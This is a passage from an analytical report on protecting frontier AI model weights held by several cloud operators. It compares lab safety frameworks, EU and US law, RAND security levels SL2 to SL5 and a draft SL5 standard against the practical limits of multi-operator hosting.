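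Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Earlier that year, however, in April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. The contractors did not work for Anthropic but had legitimate access to some of its systems, which put them in the same uncertain category as an operator's technicians.

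### What other labs have committed to

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) have published safety frameworks that mention protecting weights. The table uses the 2025 versions. Labs revise these documents often, so newer versions may set different requirements.

| Lab | Framework | Security promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Security controls for any model that reaches its "high" capability level; it describes these by type, such as access management and independent audits |
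| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommends RAND levels: about SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Protection against hacking and theft for its riskiest models, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker that is not a state |

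Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to test because it uses RAND's levels, which come with lists of measures. It is also the least affected by outside operators, since Google has its own data centers. OpenAI depends on at least six operators but describes its protections by type, which leaves it more freedom to decide what is adequate for each one.

Under Meta's qualification about commercial practicability, a lab might argue that it is not practicable to leave an operator with a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, even if that operator's security is poor. xAI's promise specifies a type of attacker, as Anthropic's did, and raises a similar question. Amazon is not a state, so a theft by a motivated executive there would seem to count. But xAI's promise covers only its own Grok models, not the Claude weights that Anthropic may place on SpaceXAI's machines.

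In each of these frameworks, a developer makes promises about its own model. Read literally, they should apply wherever the weights are, because taking the weights from CoreWeave is as much a theft as taking them from the lab's office. But the cloud operator makes no public promises in these frameworks, so the lab has to secure its cooperation by contract.

### European law

The European Union has the most detailed legal rules on weight security. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, so OpenAI is responsible for protecting the infrastructure even when Oracle owns it.

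The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. A company that signs it first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. It then chooses measures to meet that goal. The code's own list of measures includes several that bear on a lab with five operators:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
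- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- confidential computing where appropriate
- limits on who may enter the data centers, with regular inspections
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights

To complete the register, a lab would have to find out where its operators keep backups and cached copies. The inspections would need the operator's consent. The code does not strictly require a lab to inspect its operators' buildings, because signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim. The protections must last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they also cover old models that remain available to customers on a cloud platform.

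The code also uses the word "insider", so the ambiguity in Anthropic's policy could arise again. Because the code mentions contractors in its background checks, it is harder to argue that only the lab's own employees matter. However, an operator's technician may be neither an employee nor a contractor of the lab.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. Microsoft and Amazon signed as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not make them responsible under the code for the copies of GPT-6 or Claude that they host.

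The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a model's provider, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An information request about weight security would go to the lab. If the Commission asked who had entered a server room in Frankfurt, the lab would have to get the answer from the room's operator, and would need a contract entitling it to that information.

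Another European law, the NIS2 directive, does apply directly to operators. It covers cloud and data center companies as part of the EU's digital infrastructure, whether or not they develop AI. It requires them to manage security risks and to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It protects the services as a whole and has no special rule for model weights, so an operator could comply and still allow more staff near a lab's servers than the lab would want.

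### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording avoids the problem in Anthropic's policy because it covers a thief at AWS whether he counts as internal or external.

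The law lets the developer choose its practices, but fines it up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model from an operator and used it quietly, the lab would not have to report the theft under that definition.

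SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models. It could cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their own models if those are large enough, but hosting Claude gives them no duties over Claude's weights. Companies that only rent out machines, such as CoreWeave or TensorWave, have no duties under the law.

The framework that California can enforce may also differ from a lab's own safety policy. Anthropic says it uses separate compliance documents to meet laws such as SB 53 that set their own thresholds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic's separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

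New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Like SB 53, the act places its duties on the developer, so it would affect an operator only indirectly, for instance if a lab demanded faster warnings to meet the deadline. The 72 hours would probably start only when the lab learned of the incident, and an operator can be slow to tell its customers, as Fireworks was.

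President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Google and xAI also rent machines to other labs, but the cloud providers AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave did not sign.

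An auditor appointed under the accord might examine how OpenAI chooses and checks its operators, but operators that did not sign the accord would not have to let the auditor in.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for law to replace such voluntary steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators placed inside companies. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model. That assessment could cover every place where the lab plans to keep the weights, which would bring operators into it without regulating them directly.

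### What contracts and audits disclose

Most of these rules leave it to the lab to pass its duties on to the operator by contract, and little of those contracts is public. Press coverage of Anthropic's prospectus has concentrated on amounts, dates and rights to cancel. A contract could also give the lab the right to inspect buildings, read access logs, approve technicians and be warned within hours of a breach. Clinton's refusal to discuss partners is normal in the industry, since a description of the defences would help an attacker, but such refusals mean outsiders have to take a lab's word that equivalent controls exist.

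Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could object to an operator with poor security before the company signs. The officer also helps approve the company's risk assessments and reports, and makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so a narrow reading of "insider" would carry over to the contract review.

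Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures. It may redact information about organisations it works with, including where a contract with another company requires confidentiality. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer sees a nearly complete version in some cases, for example when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions are significant. Another outside reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but does not judge whether the results were good enough.

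Standard security audits provide more regular evidence. By May 2025 Anthropic held four common certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, an audit CoreWeave has also passed. But a SOC 2 audit covers the system the company has defined for it. Auditors commonly leave out the controls of a supplier such as a cloud host and list what the company assumes the supplier does. A reader would then need the host's own audit to check those assumptions. A lab with five operators would need five more reports, and would have to confirm that each covered the data centers and services the lab used.

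Independent evaluators may get closer to checking these promises. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to an outside assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could in principle read the security terms of a contract and ask how Anthropic checks that AWS or Google follows them. But Anthropic employees normally cannot enter AWS server rooms or search Amazon's internal logs, so these evaluators could not either unless Amazon agreed.

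## What each security level requires, and whether several operators can meet it

RAND's security levels don't cap the number of operators, but they do limit where a lab can keep its weights and who can access them, and these limits get stricter at each level. At SL2, RAND calls it critical to move every copy onto a limited number of systems where the lab controls and monitors access, because many other protections depend on this. For example, a lab cannot log access to a copy it doesn't know about.

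Under the detailed SL2 rule, researchers may copy the weights to another server, and some copies may go unlisted, as long as the lab either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for them. But searching the lab's network will not find a backup that an operator has made on its own storage. A thief needs only one copy, so the lab's actual security level is that of its least protected copy, wherever it is.

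Five operators can probably meet SL2 if the lab keeps track of its copies of the weights. RAND accepts the guarded data centers of standard cloud providers at this level. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, so the lab doesn't have to decide whether an operator's technician counts as an insider. Insiders are still one of the biggest risks to a system with SL2 protections.

Operators must do much more to meet the higher levels. In the table, an independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others fail.

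| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations, on machines no other customer shares | Setups physically separate from the outside world | A completely isolated network, or sealed modules inside an SL4 setup |
| Data that may leave | Limits on some ways of using the weights | A hardware cap on every connection | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
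| Confidential computing | Not required | Required when available, with protection against physical attack | Replaced by sealed modules when serving users |
| Outside companies | Security that matches the lab's | No access to the weights or the setup | Only extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

### SL3: operators as secure as the lab

At SL3, the lab must confirm that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights has security comparable to its own, so an SL3 lab needs SL3 operators. The same rule applies to the operators' own suppliers, such as landlords and repair contractors, if they could reach the weights. The intruders at Fireworks got in through such a supplier, the cloud provider that hosted its research machines.

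A lab could check some of the SL3 measures easily. Production systems must install critical security updates within seven days, but Nanos and colleagues found several cloud providers that still had Nvidia's container flaw a year after the fix. The security team must have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation's staff, whichever is more. An operator that rents space in a shared data center cannot rely on the landlord's guards. The lab would also need every operator to let an elite outside team attack its systems, with full knowledge of their design and code. AWS or Google can afford all this, but a small operator such as TensorWave might have to hire most of its security team for one customer.

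Two SL3 measures conflict with the way labs now sell their models. For weights held in a cloud, RAND calls for a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS. GovCloud serves US government agencies and their contractors. AWS sells GPT-6 Astra through its ordinary commercial regions, so OpenAI meets this measure there only if AWS separates those machines in a way it has not described.

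SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Amazon's Bedrock engine, which loads and runs Astra, looks like such a service. RAND may have meant only outside software tools, since SL3 allows cloud storage. Even so, rented capacity, where the lab's own software runs the model, fits SL3 much better than a cloud-run model service.

The limits on people apply to the whole lab, however many operators it has. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. If each of five operators had five administrators who could do so, those 25 people alone would put the lab over the limit. Confidential computing could take them out of the count, because they could copy only encrypted files. SL3 does not require confidential computing, but a lab with several operators may need it to stay under the limit.

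None of this rules out five operators at SL3, but the lab could not add one quickly, because it would have to inspect and test the new operator before sending it any weights.

### SL4: separate rooms and a cap on all outgoing data

SL4 confines the weights to protected setups with only a few carefully managed connections to the outside. A setup can be a single device or an entire data center, and a lab can have several, each with its own copy of the weights, so SL4 also allows more than one operator. However, RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide these setups, though a more specialised service might. The lab's machines need at least a separate room.

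SL4 bars third parties from ever having access to the weights or the protected setup, but an operator's technicians go inside that setup whenever a part fails. The lab could do the repairs itself, which would take trained staff at every site, or it could treat the operator's technicians as its own people and vet them accordingly. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a program comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. In the dispute over Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky was inclined to call technicians insiders, but insiders are still in scope at SL4.

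SL4 also requires hardware that caps all the data leaving a protected setup. RAND gives the example of a yearly cap equal to 5 percent of the size of the weights, though it wanted more research on the figure. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, the entire setup could send out only about 800 tokens per second. The 10-megabit-per-second cap in the earlier examples allows about 400 times as many tokens.

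A lab could serve more users by dividing its machines into more setups, each with its own cap on outgoing data, but this weakens the protection. If each of the 670 racks in the earlier example were a separate setup, together they could send out 67 terabytes a year, and a thief who controlled them all could copy the model in 11 days. Even five setups, one at each operator, could send out a total of 500 gigabytes a year, enough for a complete four-bit version of a model with one trillion weights.

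To steal the whole file, the thief would have to control setups at five companies for a year, which is much harder than controlling five setups at one company. But RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities if the model divides its work among specialised parts. It advises labs to assume four bits per weight when they set limits and to leave a large margin.

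Some of RAND's experts considered these caps extremely useful and thought a lab could impose them without seriously limiting legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. For text models with millions of users, the arithmetic supports the second group on the harm to legitimate use, at least at 5 percent. A lab with one operator would face the same problem, so serving the public at SL4 is difficult regardless of how many operators hold the weights.

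Every operator also falls short on confidential computing, because RAND wants a version that resists physical attacks and commercial GPUs do not offer one. RAND also wants the lab to audit the source code of all its hardware, and identifies GPUs and network cards as the largest gap. A lab with five types of chip would need five sets of audits, and Amazon and Google would have to open their chip designs to a competitor.

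### SL5 in RAND's report

For SL5, RAND expects a lab to train its models on a completely isolated network. At most 50 gigabytes may leave each month, in any form, and several people must review and approve each removal. Staff may use only storage devices that hold less than a hundredth of the model. Even with every removal approved, a thief would need more than three years to take out a two-terabyte model, or ten months for its four-bit version.

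The complete weights can leave the network only inside a sealed module, the tamper-resistant device that Gekker and colleagues also propose. RAND expects labs to use these modules wherever they serve users, including through a public API. With these modules, several operators could run an SL5 model, but each would have to keep the modules in a setup that meets SL4, and nobody makes them yet.

### The 2026 draft of an SL5 standard

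Thiergart and colleagues avoid the need for modules by excluding public use. Their draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, is meant for a lab that has nearly automated its AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. The draft therefore covers development, training and internal use, and the public can't reach any part of the protected network. The lab decides which models need this protection, so it could leave its weaker models with all its operators.

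The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies already use. It deliberately covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that labs can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is meant to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can still span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, as long as every site meets all the requirements. This helps with a problem Thiergart raised in 2025, that hardly any leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert.

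Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get through the other. Using two suppliers makes the weights safer here because both devices protect the same link, but when five operators each hold a copy, an attacker has to get past only one of them.

The most sensitive weights stay in weight enclaves inside this network. A lab can have several enclaves, but each must be in a single facility, and no network may connect them directly. If a transfer is too big for the enclave's outbound limit, someone has to carry it on encrypted physical media. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. When a model designs its own research experiments, they run on confined machines elsewhere in the protected network.

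The draft sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Only the top level, the weight custodians, may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present. They repeat their screening every 13 months. A custodian must escort anyone else, including a vendor's technician, the whole time.

The draft rules out some uses of several operators and allows others.

| What a lab might want to do | Does the draft allow it? |
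|---|---|
| Keep weight enclaves at two operators' sites | Yes, if both sites meet every requirement |
| Send a new model from one enclave to the other | Yes, on encrypted media |
| Train one model across both sites | Probably not with today's methods |
| Sell the model through a public API or Amazon Bedrock | No |
| Have the operator's technician replace a failed part | Yes, with a constant escort |
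| Share a building with the operator's other customers | Possibly; the draft leaves the details open |

Training is limited because machines working on the same model must constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day. They also ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state, even with several encryption devices. If not, sites would have to send even more of their traffic by courier.

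A run on a single campus, like GPT-6 Astra's in Abilene, might fit inside one enclave. For a run of that size, each of the about 1,400 racks that process the weights would need a metal enclosure to block its radio emissions. OpenAI would also have to separate the training machines from those in Abilene that answer users' requests.

Staffing gets harder with each site. Keeping two people present around the clock takes at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, so five sites would need about 45 custodians, before holidays and sick leave. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. If the stricter group is right, the custodians alone would put a lab with five SL5 sites over the limit.

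The company's chief security officer or the site's security manager certifies each site, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any real assurance. The problem is worse in a rented building, where the security manager may work for the operator and would then be certifying their own employer's site.

The chips would also have to change. The draft calls for AI chips that block the server around them from accessing them, detect tampering and run only signed code. Chip companies have to design these features in before production, so labs must request them years ahead. A lab that uses chips from five designers would have to persuade all five to add them.

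The draft's acknowledgments include security chiefs at OpenAI and Fluidstack and several Anthropic staff, but nobody then working for AWS, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave. The list was unfinished, and data center companies took part in the work. Still, it isn't clear whether those four companies would accept the heavy demands the draft would place on them.

### Other standards for AI data centers

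Standards for the lower levels are also being developed. The program of the July 2026 workshop at NIST included a talk on an SL3 standard from RAND and another on a framework for AI data center security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. The SL5 Task Force presented the government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, adapted to AI data centers, and a speaker from AWS took part. With a finished SL3 standard, a lab could put the same document into every operator's contract instead of negotiating five sets of terms.

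Existing standards are a poor substitute for these security levels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most common standards, including SOC 2, which CoreWeave has passed, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models, which they were not designed to meet. For example, companies lack a shared way to classify checkpoints as critical data or weight theft as a type of incident. Standard monitoring tools may also fail to keep up with the traffic between AI chips.

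As a result, labs and operators either treat AI sites like any other data center or improvise their own controls. Five operators might improvise five different sets of controls, which an auditor could not easily compare. The think tank recommends starting from NIST's existing controls and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 draft does. It also recommends treating the network that manages the servers as the most sensitive one on the site, because an attacker who controls it can spread across the cluster. However, its analysis covers only data centers with a single owner and a single tenant. It expects other forms of ownership to make the problem more complicated, and these would include one lab's model in five companies' buildings.

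### Five ways to use several operators

A lab that wants high security with several operators has five main options. The table applies the requirements from RAND and the SL5 draft to each. The entries are judgments, since neither group has rated these arrangements.

| Arrangement | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Cost in capacity | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard at every operator | Yes, once all pass | Only with special facilities at each | Unrealistic | Loss of any operator that fails | Mostly kept |
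| Best models at a few hardened sites | Yes | Possible, with few users | Possible for internal use | Best models limited to those sites | Weaker with the chosen operators |
| Lab-controlled cells in operators' buildings | Yes | Best fit with today's technology | Possible for internal use | Slower to build and needs lab staff | Mixed |
| Sealed modules | Yes | Yes | The only route to public use | None available yet | Strong with operators, weak with the module maker |
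| Government-accredited regions | Yes | A good start | A starting point | Few machines | Few operators qualify |

Holding every operator to one standard changes the least about how labs work. The lab writes one set of requirements, tests each operator against it, and sends weights only to those that pass. This suits SL3, where the measures are strict but familiar. Enforcement is difficult because a lab locked into long contracts can't easily drop an operator that fails. The lab would have to set the standard before signing, or keep paying and use the failed operator's machines for less sensitive models.

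Operators may also want someone to share the cost of hardening their sites. Thiergart suggested that governments offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to sites that reach a certain security level. These incentives could make a hardened site worthwhile for an operator even if no lab paid extra for it.

A lab can keep its most capable models at one or two operators with hardened sites and use the rest for older models and research. Suppose it rents a gigawatt of computing capacity, split evenly among five operators, and hardens the sites of two. Its best model can then use up to 400 megawatts. If the model needs 250 megawatts, the lab loses little, although it has to move other work to the other three operators. If demand for the model reaches 500 megawatts, customers have to wait or accept a weaker model.

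The lab could still sell the model through a third cloud company, which would pass each request to a hardened site. That company would lose the income from running the model, and some customers would object to their data leaving its cloud. The two chosen operators would also have a stronger position in the next negotiation, because they would know the lab could not quickly move its most valuable work. Anthropic's new restricted clusters for its most sensitive models are a step toward this arrangement.

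This arrangement could reach SL5 for internal use if the sites met the draft's requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A lab could do that only if the buildings already existed. The institute thinks that, by default, labs will probably automate AI research before any of them reaches SL5.

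In a **lab-controlled cell**, the lab rents a locked hall in an operator's building and runs the machines, the network and the control plane itself. The operator supplies power, cooling and the outer guards. This removes the operator's administrators, who are the hardest people for a lab to check, and provides the separate room that SL4 requires. The lab still has to trust the operator not to let anyone tamper with the building.

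Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe hardware that could suit such a cell, which they proposed so that countries could check that chips were not secretly training large models. A group of, say, 128 chips has fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside, which can carry text answers but not training updates. They judged that data centers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology. The slow link would also slow the theft of weights, although a lab would have to set its speed far lower to meet RAND's 5 percent example.

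Cells reduce the lab's flexibility. The lab cannot borrow extra machines from the operator's public cloud during a busy week, and it needs its own repair staff at each site. It may also lose access to Trainium chips unless Amazon agrees to let a lab run the machines. On the other hand, the operator acts more like a landlord, and more companies can compete for that role than for a cloud provider's. Once the lab has installed its equipment, though, moving out is slow and expensive.

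Sealed modules would suit a lab with many operators best, because it could choose operators, including small ones, largely on price and delivery date. For SL5, though, every site would still need SL4 protection around the modules.

A simpler device might come sooner than the complete module. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor would monitor what the chip does, so the weights would still need other protection. A lab that put one company's modules everywhere would also depend heavily on that company.

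**Government-accredited regions.** The lab keeps its weights in parts of the cloud that the government has approved for sensitive work, such as GovCloud, which RAND gives as an example for SL3. At SL4, a lab must apply controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's approval program for cloud services that handle unclassified data, but it does not need the certificate. Regions for classified data have stricter controls. Government-accredited regions are the only one of the five arrangements that several operators already run at a high level of security.

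### The precedent of classified clouds

In December 2022 the US Defense Department awarded a shared contract worth up to $9 billion to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud services up to the Top Secret level. All four now rent machines to OpenAI. A company needs separate government authorisation to hold data at each level of secrecy, and for Secret data it has to meet a standard called Impact Level 6. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of SL5 controls, that standard is also the starting point for SL5.

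This is the best available evidence that competing cloud companies can each meet a security standard that someone else sets and checks. To do so, the companies built separate regions for classified work, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet, instead of upgrading their ordinary clouds. If a lab asked its operators for the same thing, they would already have experience doing it.

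The contract shows that each of the four companies can earn the government's trust, but it doesn't show that one secret is as safe in four clouds as in one. A government agency usually runs a particular system in one cloud, so a spy who breaks into Oracle's classified region gets what is stored there and nothing from Amazon's. A lab would store the same weights in both, so a spy could steal them from either.

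Approval also doesn't prove that a cloud is secure. A cloud with every required control can still lose data to a capable state, and a government that discovered such a theft might keep it quiet. Clearances have also failed to stop spies. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who passed information to Russia and Cuba, respectively, for years while they held clearances. SL5 also goes beyond the Secret level, since RAND wants protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

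Labs can't grant security clearances or search the records behind them. The draft standard uses a private version of the government's background questionnaire, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. Only the government and its contractors can get the stronger encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency. The draft suggests that labs may need classified contracts or new laws to close these gaps.

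Thiergart considers US government security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many engineers who are not US citizens, some in positions that are hard to fill. Thiergart also expects that compartmentalizing information as strictly as most US insider programs do would slow research too much.

The two uses also differ in scale. Classified regions serve a limited number of known users on closed networks, while a lab needs hundreds of megawatts of the newest chips, and its public models have to be available to anyone with an internet connection. Accredited regions could therefore hold a lab's most sensitive internal models long before they could run a service like ChatGPT.

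They would also leave a lab with little choice of provider. The 2022 contract went to four companies, none of them a GPU specialist such as CoreWeave or Lambda. A lab that kept its best models only with those four would be choosing between Oracle and three companies that build rival models.
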